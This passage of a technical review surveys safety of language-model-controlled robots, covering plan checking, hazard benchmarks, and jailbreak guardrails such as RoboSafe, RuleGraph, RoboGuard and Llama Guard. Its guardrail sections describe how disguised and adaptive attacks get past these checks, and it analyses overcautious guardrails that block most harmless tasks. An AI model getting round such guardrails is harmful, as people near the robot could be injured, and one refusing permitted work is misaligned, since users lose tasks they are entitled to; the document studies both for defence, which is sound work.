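A plan that refers only to real objects can still leave out a step. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to look for such gaps before the robot moves. The model first translates the instruction into temporal logic. It then goes through the plan one action at a time, using the neighbouring actions and the terms of the formula to determine whether to keep, move or remove the action, or add a missing prerequisite. The program repeats this check until the plan stops changing.

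In one example, a robot plans to make tea by checking the timer, heating water, preparing a cup, pouring tea, adding sugar, stirring, pouring tea again and serving. The verifier removes the second pouring and adds a tea bag before the water.

Grigorev and colleagues tested the method on household plans written by the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model. They compared each plan with a reference plan and counted the differences.

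| Average per plan | Unchecked | Checked by the same Llama model | Checked by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing actions | 10.28 | 11.18 | 10.17 |
| Extra actions | 9.14 | 9.13 | 8.32 |
| Order errors | 16.48 | 15.12 | 9.47 |

Order errors fell by 43% with Claude, but the number of missing actions hardly changed. The missing actions are more worrying for safety because Grigorev and colleagues found that they included safety checks. The order count is also hard to interpret because it compares each plan with the reference plan position by position. If a planner adds one needless step at the start of a perfect four-step plan, every later action shifts by one position and the plan scores five order errors. A valid plan that differs from the reference also loses points, and nobody executed the plans to see whether they worked.

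The temporal logic contributed little. Without it, order errors rose only from 9.47 to 9.80. The formula for the tea example shows why it may not help much:

$$F(\text{heat water}) \wedge F(\text{add tea}) \wedge F(\text{serve}).$$

It does not specify the order of the steps, so a robot that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. VerifyLLM therefore relies on a language model's judgement and lacks the kind of guarantee that formal rule checking gives.

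### Confirming that each step worked

No check made beforehand can catch a gripper that closes without grasping anything. The robot has to compare the expected result of each step with its sensor readings, and then continue, try again or ask for help. This comparison can be wrong. For example, Google's newest planner often misjudged a task's progress from video. Detecting whether a gripper is holding something is probably easier, and a force sensor may be able to do it.

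*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how often VLAs continue as if a failed step had succeeded. It counted a grasp hallucination when the gripper closed without touching the object, a transport hallucination when the closed, empty gripper moved towards the destination, and a place hallucination when the gripper opened there while empty. It did not count grasps that touched the object but slipped.

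OpenVLA made at least one such error in 70.0% of its simulated rollouts, and π0.5, which ran in a different simulator, did so in 40.0%. OpenVLA moved on with an empty gripper in 38.0% of its rollouts. It completed the task despite an earlier hallucination in 10% of rollouts.

Lee and colleagues changed the VLA instead of adding a separate check. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the VLA's hidden state into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once. Some features became active around hallucinations and others during successful steps. The team chose five of each and retrained the VLA to minimise

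$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hallucinated}}\big[\overline{z_{\text{forget}}^2}\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}\big[\overline{z_{\text{retain}}}\big],$$

where $z$ is the strength of a feature, the bars denote averages over the chosen features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between suppressing one group and strengthening the other.

For OpenVLA, the share of rollouts with a hallucination fell to 44.0%, and task success rose from 26.0% to 58.0%. For π0.5, the share fell to 22.9%, and success rose from 41.9% to 54.3%. A cruder method, which trained the VLAs to avoid whatever they had done in hallucinated rollouts, reduced success to zero for OpenVLA and 4.8% for π0.5. In 50 rollouts on a physical arm, the share that failed with a hallucination fell by an average of 22 percentage points.

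The retrained VLAs still hallucinated often enough to need an outcome check. All the tasks involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Checking outcomes would also be harder for a separate checker than for the simulator's scoring program, which has access to each object's exact position. A test that gives the checker these positions will overstate how well the checker would work on a ward.

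### Dangers that a correct plan overlooks

A plan can pass all these checks and still hurt somebody. Suppose a person tells a robot, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby," and the robot puts the knife on the table. The knife and the table both exist, the action is possible, and the knife ends up where planned, but the child can reach it. A safer plan would be to put the knife in a closed drawer.

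Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, describe a text-only test in which both kinds of error occurred. A model had to choose a direction during a fire, and the prompt mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 attempts. In 32 it chose the documents, which were part of the scenario, so the error was a failure to prioritize the danger. In the remaining attempt it made a factual error by choosing a server room that the scenario had never mentioned. A test that looked only for invented places would therefore have caught one of the 33 unsafe answers. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time. All 100 attempts used the same prompt, so these proportions might not hold for other emergencies.

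The knife example comes from *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026), which tested for overlooked dangers on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks based on household planning tests, a database of social norms and injury records from US emergency departments. A language model turned this material into planning problems, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that passed the automatic checks.

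Each task includes a hidden danger counter. The planner is given its available actions and the state of the scene, such as a child being near the table, but not which actions are dangerous. A program then runs the plan step by step and updates the counter. Putting a knife on the table, for example, raises it only if the child is near. A plan counts as safe if it reaches the goal with the counter at zero, so the test doesn't need another language model to judge safety.

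Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. They measured feasibility $F$, the share of tasks with a working plan, and safety intention $SI$, the share in which the plan triggered no danger. They based $SI$ only on whether the planner chose a dangerous action, ignoring whether each step was possible.

| Planner | Working plan ($F$) | No danger triggered ($SI$) |
|---|---|---|
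| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview almost always found a working plan, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to feasibility and only 4.5 to safety intention. The share of tasks completed safely, $S$, closely followed

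$$S \approx F \times SI.$$

A model that finds a working plan for half its tasks and avoids danger half the time will complete about a quarter of the tasks safely. If a larger model always finds a working plan but is no better at avoiding danger, its safety score doubles to 50%, and so does the share of tasks for which it produces a dangerous plan that works. A rising safety score can therefore hide an increase in harmful plans that a robot could carry out.

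Reasoning before answering did not reliably solve the problem. It raised DeepSeek's feasibility score by 47.8 points and its safety intention score by about 10, but it made two Qwen models worse at planning. The three models with the highest safety intention scores were all proprietary and used reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't identify why they scored highest because the companies don't publish enough about their training.

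Longer plans mainly reduced feasibility, while needing extra steps to stay safe mainly reduced safety. Tasks that risked breaching privacy or social norms made up 18.4% of the tasks that all seven models in a comparison group completed safely, and 40.0% of those that none did. In one such task, the risk was that a delivery robot would interrupt a church service. In another test, the team added irrelevant actions to GPT-5-mini's options. It still found working plans almost every time, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points. A robot in a hospital has many irrelevant options, so a planner that does well on a tidy test prompt may overlook more dangers there.

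The team chose difficult tasks, so these rates do not estimate how often a household robot would cause harm. The team ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and later models may do better.

### VLAs around hands and obstacles

Testers have to watch how a VLA moves to find out whether it overlooks dangers. *LIBERO-Safety*, a June 2026 benchmark by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, contains 75 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. Sixty test movement, and the other 15 test whether a model recognises a hazardous instruction.

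They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of the two easier levels and kept the hardest level for testing. Each VLA attempted each task ten times with each of three training seeds. Any violation of a safety rule ended the attempt and counted as a failure. The table gives success rates at the easiest and hardest levels for four of the VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, and GR00T N1.6 comes from Nvidia.

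| Task group | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a safe part | 6.0% / 4.0% | 50.0% / 1.3% | 78.7% / 35.3% | 64.7% / 19.3% |
| Working with a simulated person | 4.0% / 0.7% | 68.0% / 68.7% | 84.7% / 83.3% | 74.7% / 73.3% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 13.3% / 12.7% | 65.3% / 40.0% | 58.0% / 56.7% | 55.3% / 52.7% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 0.0% / 0.0% | 61.3% / 42.7% | 55.3% / 51.3% | 50.7% / 50.0% |

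Cui and colleagues report that the performance of several models collapsed almost completely at the hardest level. The better VLAs had this problem mainly with grasping, where the objects lay in unfamiliar orientations. Rewording the instruction or replacing the obstacles with unfamiliar ones had little effect on π0.5.

The success rate also does not distinguish unsafe attempts from merely unsuccessful ones. On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%. The remaining 38.7% failed without a collision, often because the robot stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded in 87.0% of attempts and never collided, so most of these tasks were physically possible.

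Collisions can increase while the success rate stays almost the same. Rearranging the objects on the table lowered π0.5's success rate only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. A hospital that tracked only completed jobs would miss the increase in collisions.

For the 15 tasks about hazardous instructions, the team showed two reasoning models a still image and asked whether the requested action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtler trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. The team did not give this test to the eight VLAs, so it does not show whether they would recognise such hazards. Deliberate attempts to provoke harm need separate tests, with an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

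### What simulation cannot show

The planners in HEAL and DESPITE are given text descriptions of their surroundings, whereas a real robot would have to detect a child before it could plan around them. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on failures in real systems. This is reasonable for a given task, since a planner that ignores a child described in text is unlikely to do better with a blurry image, but their selection of hard tasks raises the measured failure rates. LIBERO-Safety uses simulated camera images with added noise, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully reproduce physical contact, hardware delays or people's unpredictable behaviour.

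A simulator also counts only the hazards someone has put into it. DESPITE accepts the plan that puts the knife in a drawer. If the child can open the drawer, the plan is still dangerous, but DESPITE counts no hazard unless the task's code includes that possibility. Injury records and human reviewers help with hazards people already know about, but they help less with new ones that robots create, such as a machine that stops in front of a fire exit to wait for instructions.

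A model can improve some safety scores by refusing everything. Such a model would name no absent objects in HEAL and refuse 100% of LIBERO-Safety's hazardous instructions. Its safety intention score in DESPITE would also be 100% under the benchmark's formula, because an empty plan triggers no danger. The share of tasks completed safely is a better headline figure, because this model would score zero on it. RoboGuard's tests guarded against the same problem by including safe tasks, although only a few.

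For tests of refusal, the simplest correction is to include harmless instructions that closely resemble the hazardous ones and report

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{hazardous}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. RoboBrain2.0's 80% refusal rate would be a good result if it accepted nearly all the harmless versions, but worthless if it also refused 80% of those.

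## Adversarial tests of guardrails against jailbreaking

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same hazardous instructions, but an attacker can try another approach after a refusal. Researchers have repeatedly jailbroken robots controlled by language models, both in simulation and on physical machines. Many proposed defences are guardrails, which are separate checks that can block or change the model's output.

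### Where a guardrail can sit

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The arm makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Whether a guardrail can detect the danger depends on what information it has and when it runs.

A check on the instruction runs before the planner starts and can stop an openly harmful request almost at once, but "pour the water" reads the same whether or not a hand is under the spout. A check on perception uses the camera images and may detect the hand. Kim and colleagues suggest adding other sensors to cross-check the cameras, which would also help against somebody who tampers with the scene.

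A check on the whole plan can catch steps that are harmless alone but dangerous together, such as putting a fork in a microwave and then switching it on. But it can't run until the planner finishes, and it misses later changes, such as a child walking into the room. Some guardrails therefore check each action just before the robot carries it out, using the latest information about the room. By then the robot may be partway through a task where stopping is itself unsafe, such as carrying a full kettle.

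A check on the robot's movement, such as a control barrier filter, is hard to bypass with prompts, but it would let the robot pour water from a kettle onto a person's hand as long as the kettle touched nothing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a robot needs at least two gates. A decision gate rejects unsuitable plans and asks for a new plan or a clarification, and an action gate limits the commands sent to the motors. Nothing the model proposes should be able to reach the motors without passing through these gates.

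### Rules that a program runs before each action

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail of the same name that checks individual actions. A vision-language model writes safety rules for the current scene as short pieces of code, and a Python interpreter runs them.

Before each action, the model lists the visible objects and their properties, such as whether they are sharp. The program then looks up the three most similar cases in a memory of earlier actions, each labelled benign or risky. It scores the similarity of case $i$ as

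$$S_i = \omega_i\left[\lambda \cos(q_{\text{act}}, k_{\text{act},i}) + (1-\lambda)\cos(q_{\text{ctx}}, k_{\text{ctx},i})\right],$$

where the two cosines measure how closely the action and its context match the stored case. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the action counts for slightly more than the context. The weight $\omega_i$ compensates for the fact that benign cases far outnumber risky ones. Using these cases as examples, the model writes conditions for danger, for instance that the robot is holding a knife. If any of them is true, the program blocks the action.

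Other dangers develop over several steps. At the start of a task, the model derives rules about the order of actions from the instruction, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks such a rule, the guardrail inserts the missing action and lets the task continue.

RoboSafe's developers tested it in a simulated household with three planners based on GPT-4o. Without a guardrail, the planners carried out 84.1% of hazardous instructions on average, compared with 4.8% with RoboSafe. Success on safe tasks fell only from 96.2% to 89.0%. With ThinkSafe, an earlier guardrail that uses a model to judge each action, the planners carried out 7.6% of hazardous instructions but completed only 24.1% of safe tasks. RoboSafe did less well on long tasks with rules about order, where it raised the share of safe plans from 10.0% to 36.7%.

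With RoboSafe, the robot carried out 5.2% of hazardous instructions under one kind of jailbreak. The RoboSafe paper attributes this result to reasoning that relies on observations and past actions, independently of the attacker's words. The design is only partly independent of those words, because the model derives the rules about order from the instruction, and the instruction also affects which past cases the program retrieves. RoboGuard's second model, by contrast, never receives the user's message.

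RoboSafe's memory is another possible weakness. RoboSafe adds new rules to it if their code runs without an error, without establishing that the rules are right, so an overcautious rule could become an example for later ones. The physical evidence is two demonstrations in which RoboSafe stopped a small arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure below.

### Completing the safe part of an instruction

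Blocking a request can also stop a robot from doing harmless tasks. Suppose somebody asks a robot to put a remote control, two books and a cup on the couch, switch on the television, and balance an open bottle on top of it. A guardrail that can only accept or reject the whole request must either allow the bottle or block the other tasks too.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues built RuleGraph to handle such mixed requests (*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, 2026). A language model splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole. It also looks for parts that are dangerous only in combination, and removes as few as it can to break up the combination. The remaining parts define a safe goal, which in this example covers the tidying and the television.

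A language model first turns six general principles, such as keeping exits clear, into rules for the objects in the building, without access to the instruction. RuleGraph then selects the relevant rules and writes a separate plan for each one. A simulator checks whether the robot could physically carry out each plan, and another call to the language model judges whether the plan obeys its rule. The judge isn't given the planner's explanation, so a persuasive justification can't affect its judgment. RuleGraph then combines the plans in pairs and checks each new plan against the rules of both. With $n$ rules, it reaches a single plan after at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds.

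Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph on the 70 attacks from RoboGuard's benchmark and on 97 longer instructions of their own, most of which mix safe and harmful parts. The robot had to refuse pure attacks and, when given a mixed instruction, complete every safe part and leave out the harmful one.

| Guardrail | Pure attacks: harm in final plan | Pure attacks: handled correctly | Long instructions: harm in final plan | Long instructions: handled correctly |
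|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

The large gap in the last column partly reflects the scoring, because RoboGuard and SafePlan could not accept only part of an instruction. But they also allowed more harm. For example, in response to a request to leave an oven running with its door open, RoboGuard's second model wrote a formula that forbade the robot to turn the oven off.

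RuleGraph also blocked every attack on the RoboGuard benchmark when the attacker could see the results of its internal checks. Attacks with the same kind of access succeeded 10.0% of the time against RoboGuard and 8.6% against SafePlan.

Zero failures in 97 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.0%, at 95% confidence. The checks are not fully independent, because they all run on GPT-4o. If RuleGraph wrongly classifies a part as safe, it may then discard a rule that would make that part impossible, so one mistake can disable a later check.

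To test whether the separate plans helped, Taheri and colleagues gave all the rules to a single planner. It handled 65 of the 97 instructions correctly and let two attacks through, while the full system handled 81 correctly and let none through. The gain in completed work is therefore much clearer than the gain in safety. The separate plans also take a lot of computation. With eight rules, RuleGraph may need 15 plans, and each can go through up to seven rounds of writing and judging, for up to 210 calls to a language model.

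### Six guardrails under the same attacks

Comparing guardrails across papers is difficult because each team chooses its own robot, attacks and tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested each of six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. They used 300 hazardous instructions, from fire risks to poisoning, and 300 safe ones. They disguised the hazardous instructions with five attacks, three based on fixed templates and two automated. The planner was either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2.

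Llama Guard 3 Vision, a general safety classifier, and EMBGuard, a classifier trained for robots, each checked either the instruction or the finished plan. MADRA had several language models debate the instruction, and RoboGuard checked plans. AgentSpec compared each action with fixed rules, and RoboSafe also checked actions.

A bypass is a hazardous instruction that the guardrail never intervened on. Completed harm is counted separately, because the robot may fail to carry out an instruction that gets past the guardrail. The table covers the versions without camera images and averages results across the five attacks.

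| Guardrail and what it checked | Bypass, DeepSeek | Completed harm, DeepSeek | Completed harm, GPT-4o | False alarms, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 41.9% | 47.7% | not applicable |
| Llama Guard, instruction | 40.3% | 17.7% | 20.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard, plan | 48.3% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| EMBGuard, instruction | 32.1% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 40.3% | 18.2% | 19.6% | 26.8% |
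| MADRA, instruction | 47.9% | 24.6% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard, plan | 92.7% | 23.7% | 23.9% | 3.3% |
| AgentSpec, each action | 79.9% | 31.6% | 35.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 22.5% | 15.1% | 5.8% | 74.9% |

Every guardrail reduced completed harm, but none was best on every measure. RoboSafe had the best defence figures with both planners but also the most false alarms. With GPT-4o, it reduced completed harm by 88% but wrongly intervened on 91.0% of safe instructions. The robot completed only 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail, a relative drop of 83%.

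The measure suggested earlier for refusal tests subtracts the share of harmless instructions blocked from the share of hazardous ones blocked. On this measure, RoboSafe scores 1.8 points with GPT-4o as the planner and 2.5 with DeepSeek, hardly better than a guardrail that blocks everything, which would score 0. Llama Guard scores 57 on instructions with either planner.

These results contradict the 89.0% success on safe tasks that RoboSafe's developers reported. Unfamiliar tasks probably don't explain the difference, because the developers drew RoboSafe's first examples from the same collection of household tasks that both tests used. However, the two tests used different planners and set-ups. Until the cause is known, the independent result should probably count for more, because Wang and colleagues ran every guardrail under the same conditions.

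RoboGuard's results also vary with the test. In simulation, its developers found that automated attacks led to unsafe behaviour in 2.3% of attempts. Taheri and colleagues measured 5.7% when they repeated attacks from the same benchmark, and 23.9% in the household setting with GPT-4o. The lowest figure came from a robot that drove around inspecting things, whereas a household robot handles knives, stoves and water.

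The bypass rate probably makes RoboGuard look less effective than it is. Wang and colleagues say that RoboGuard keeps the rate of completed harm low by making the planner revise unsafe plans. The attacks counted as bypasses may therefore include some where RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted a safer one.

Wang and colleagues also gave the two classifiers the robot's camera image, and both then missed more attacks. Bypasses of Llama Guard's instruction check rose from 40.0% to 54.5% with GPT-4o. They suggest that an ordinary kitchen in the picture makes a request seem less suspicious. False alarms fell too, but by less than blocked attacks did, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from 57 points to 44 for Llama Guard on instructions and from 31 to 14 for EMBGuard on plans.

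Delay varied even more. The classifiers added between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per safe task and AgentSpec added almost none, while RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. Safe tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe as without a guardrail when the model was GPT-4o, and 20.4 times as long when it was DeepSeek. These ratios understate RoboSafe's delay, because a task that it blocks ends early.

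RoboSafe reports 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action. A typical call to a large vision-language model takes longer than that, so the figure probably leaves out the time needed to write the rules.

The stage at which a guardrail checks for attacks also affects how soon it stops them. When checking instructions, Llama Guard stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot took for the same tasks. When checking plans, it took 30% to 88% of that time. AgentSpec took 51% to 115%, and by then the robot had carried out part of the plan.

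When Wang and colleagues averaged five measures with equal weight, Llama Guard's text-only check on instructions ranked first and RoboSafe ranked last. All twelve versions ranked in the same order with both planners. A hospital would probably not give a completed hazard the same weight as a short delay, so it would need its own ranking. It should also expect more completed harm from a more capable planner with the same guardrail. The GPT-4o robot finished only about two-thirds of its safe tasks even when nothing interfered, so some attacks presumably failed because the robot could not complete the task.

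### What false alarms cost a busy robot

When attacks are rare, Llama Guard's 2.7% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If the corridor robot receives 200 instructions a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, an attack will arrive about every 50 days. In that time, the guardrail will block about 268 harmless instructions. It has about a 60% chance of catching the attack, so there will be around 450 false alarms for each correct one. Staff who have approved hundreds of harmless requests after an alarm will probably approve the attack too.

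Five interruptions a day might be tolerable, but a guardrail that checks every action has many more opportunities for error. If it wrongly blocks a share $f$ of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it interrupts a job of $n$ actions with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 1\%$ and 20 actions per job, the guardrail interrupts 18% of jobs, or 36 a day. If a nurse takes ten minutes to clear each one, the robot stands still for six hours a day. The same formula could explain how RoboSafe stops so much useful work, since a guardrail that wrongly blocked 21% of harmless actions would stop 91% of ten-action tasks.

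To keep interruptions below 1% of jobs, the hospital would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per action. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 harmless test actions with no false alarms. Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph on 40 safe instructions and found no false refusals. That result is encouraging, but still compatible with a true rate of 7.2%, or 14 wrongly refused jobs a day.

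*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals by pairing a harmful request with a closely matched harmless one for each of 590 images. In one pair, the harmful request is to smash a water bottle and the harmless one is to put it carefully in a drawer. The planner was a preview version of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which the team considered the state of the art. It only had to say whether it would accept each request, so the results cover its decisions and not robot behaviour.

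Yeke and colleagues compared RoboGuard with a prompt from Google researchers that tells the model to consider safety. The table gives simple averages over the six sets of images.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused under attack | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 93.7% |
| Safety prompt | 65.9% | 97.8% |
| RoboGuard | 65.1% | 100% |

Yeke and colleagues found that the overall performance of the two defences differed by less than the margin of error. Neither helped much against the most effective attack, which succeeded in at least 93% of cases on four of the six image sets with either defence. On a set of driving images, the safety prompt slightly reduced the refusal rate, from 57.5% to 54.5%.

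The last column is odd because a guardrail that only blocks requests can't make a robot accept more of them, so adding RoboGuard must have changed something else about how the system answered. RoboGuard also needs a map and a list of the robot's functions, which Yeke and colleagues had to construct for still images. They found that the system sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" when it translated a request into a plan, and RoboGuard could not react to a danger the plan no longer mentioned.

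### Safety around the model or inside it

Given these errors and delays, developers could instead train the robot's model to refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous actions itself. SafeVLA takes this approach with VLAs. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and adds a limit on unsafe behaviour. In simplified form, training solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

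where $R$ is the reward for completing tasks, $C$ is the cost of safety violations and $d$ is the permitted average. The trained VLA needs no second model to approve each movement. However, a limit on the average can hold even if the remaining violations are severe.

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) train language-model planners in two stages. The model first imitates plans that a formal checker has verified. It then writes its own plans and receives rewards based on whether they reach the goal and obey the safety rules. Fan and colleagues report that their models planned more safely than much larger proprietary ones. The test problems were new, but they came from the same four kinds of task as the training problems, such as stacking blocks and loading a ferry, and used safety rules that people had written down. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the planners would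 handle hazards that nobody has listed.

RoboJailBench provides stronger evidence for training models to refuse harmful requests. Without any attack or added defence, five commercial models refused between 88.4% and 98.3% of the harmful requests and accepted between 94.9% and 99.5% of the harmless ones. They distinguished the two much better than any guardrail did in the household tests, although those guardrails faced disguised requests. The only model tested under attack refused an average of 59.3% of harmful requests, down from 88.4%.

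In a 2026 ICML position paper, Kim and colleagues make this kind of failure their main objection, because however well a model behaves on average, nothing stops its mistakes from reaching the motors. They also argue that engineers can inspect and update a separate guardrail without retraining the robot's model. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) likewise calls for layered guardrails that take the robot's surroundings into account.

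The camps that favor safety training and external guardrails overlap. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), Robey and colleagues recommend training on safety data as well as explicit rules for the model and checks at several stages. Kim and colleagues present guardrails as a complement to retraining. Fan and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only when their trained planner works with an external assurance system. They say this combination also makes planning more efficient, presumably because the assurance system rejects fewer plans.

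Researchers still disagree about how much safety the outer layers can provide. Most of the guardrails in these tests check text, such as an instruction, a plan or the name of an action. A VLA produces no plan, so guardrails can check only its instruction, camera images and movements, and a movement filter cannot distinguish a mug from a hand unless something else identifies the hand. Training therefore seems hard to replace with outer layers, at least for VLAs.

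Several layers can also make a robot too cautious. Kim and colleagues discuss a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards it. A strict rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot with the pan still in its gripper. They propose that the decision gate let the robot continue if the action gate can keep it one metre from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 metres. The design is sensible, but they offer it as an illustration and have not tested it.

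Kim and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails built on foundation models may share training data with the robot's model and make the same mistakes. The effect on safety could be large. With DeepSeek as the planner, Llama Guard missed 40.3% of attacks when it checked instructions, and EMBGuard missed 32.1%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only

$$0.403 \times 0.321 \approx 12.9\%.$$

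If every attack that EMBGuard missed also got past Llama Guard, the figure would stay at 32.1% with both guardrails in place. False alarms would still rise to 20.3% of safe instructions if the two guardrails raised them independently. Wang and colleagues tested each guardrail separately, so their results can't settle which case is closer to the truth. Running both on the same attacks and counting those that get past both would settle it. Until somebody does this, an assurance case should assume that the pair blocks no more attacks than the better guardrail alone.

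## What physical trials and incident records can show

Most of the guardrail comparisons ran in simulation, and the physical trials were short. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests to a physical robot, and Corsi and colleagues' split controller finished 18 physical runs without a collision. An upper bound on the failure rate is easy to calculate when a trial has no failures.

### How much a clean record proves

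Suppose a robot fails at each job with probability $p$, independently of its other jobs. The chance that it completes $n$ jobs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record of this length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. For 20 clean trials the bound is 13.9%. A robot that fails one job in eight would still complete all 20 without failing about 7% of the time. The bound is 15.3% for the 18 runs by Corsi and colleagues and 8.2% for RoboGuard's 35 requests.

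The last column shows how long the corridor robot would take to collect each record at 200 jobs a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | a tenth of a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | half a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 41 years |

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict for a hospital, since it allows one failure every 50 days. A single failure during the 30,000 trials raises the total needed to about 47,000. Good robots will often miss this standard through bad luck, since even one that fails once in 20,000 jobs, half the target rate, has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure.

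DARPA (2017) made the same objection to physical trials when it announced Assured Autonomy, a research programme on systems that learn. Some developers of self-driving cars wanted to show that their vehicles were at least as safe as human drivers by comparing accident rates over a given distance. DARPA called it "prohibitive" to establish safety by this method alone, because it would take millions of trials and perhaps decades. DARPA was promoting an alternative it was about to fund, but the table supports its estimate for failures as rare as one in a million. DARPA also warned that simulation, which can supply the missing trials cheaply, gives very little confidence about rare and severe events.

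### Trials that do not resemble use

The calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample of the jobs the robot will do. If every trial involves the same trolley under the same lights, 30,000 trials may show little more than a few hundred would.

Suppose a share $s$ of real jobs contain something that never came up in the trials, such as an oxygen cylinder or a child in a cardboard box. The failure rate in use is then

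$$p_{\text{use}} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{tested}} + s\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

The trials limit $p_{\text{tested}}$, but $p_{\text{new}}$ could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. If $s$ is 1%, the upper bound after 30,000 clean trials is about 1.01%, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. Another million trials with chairs and trolleys would hardly lower that bound, and nobody knows $s$ in an open environment. Trials that use ordinary requests also don't test for jailbreaks.

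The calculation also applies only while the robot's model stays unchanged. When the supplier changes the model's weights, the robot has a new failure rate, and the count restarts from zero. The hospital's 30,000 trials take five months, and the supplier may replace the model before they are finished. According to DARPA, the assurance methods of 2017 rested on the assumption that a system stops learning once it is in use. Frequent updates violate that assumption even if the robot learns nothing on the ward.

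When a robot gets a new model, earlier brake tests remain valid if the robot's speed and load stay within the tested range, but tests of how well the planner recognises a fire door are no longer valid.

### RoboArena and a wider range of conditions

One way to make trials more representative is to have many people in many places choose them. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven VLAs at seven universities. All the sites used the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable table with a gripper and cameras.

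An evaluator requests two VLAs from a central server, which withholds their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both VLAs one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, states which VLA did better and explains why. Scenes and tasks can vary freely between comparisons, so laboratories don't have to reproduce each other's lighting or furniture.

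The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To obtain a reference ranking, they also ran the other five VLAs on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 10,783 rollouts up to 17 July 2026. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that the growth has been uneven. Some teams that volunteered often did not finish their assigned evaluations, and the leaderboard now flags VLAs that have few results.

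The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each VLA an ability $\theta$ and sets

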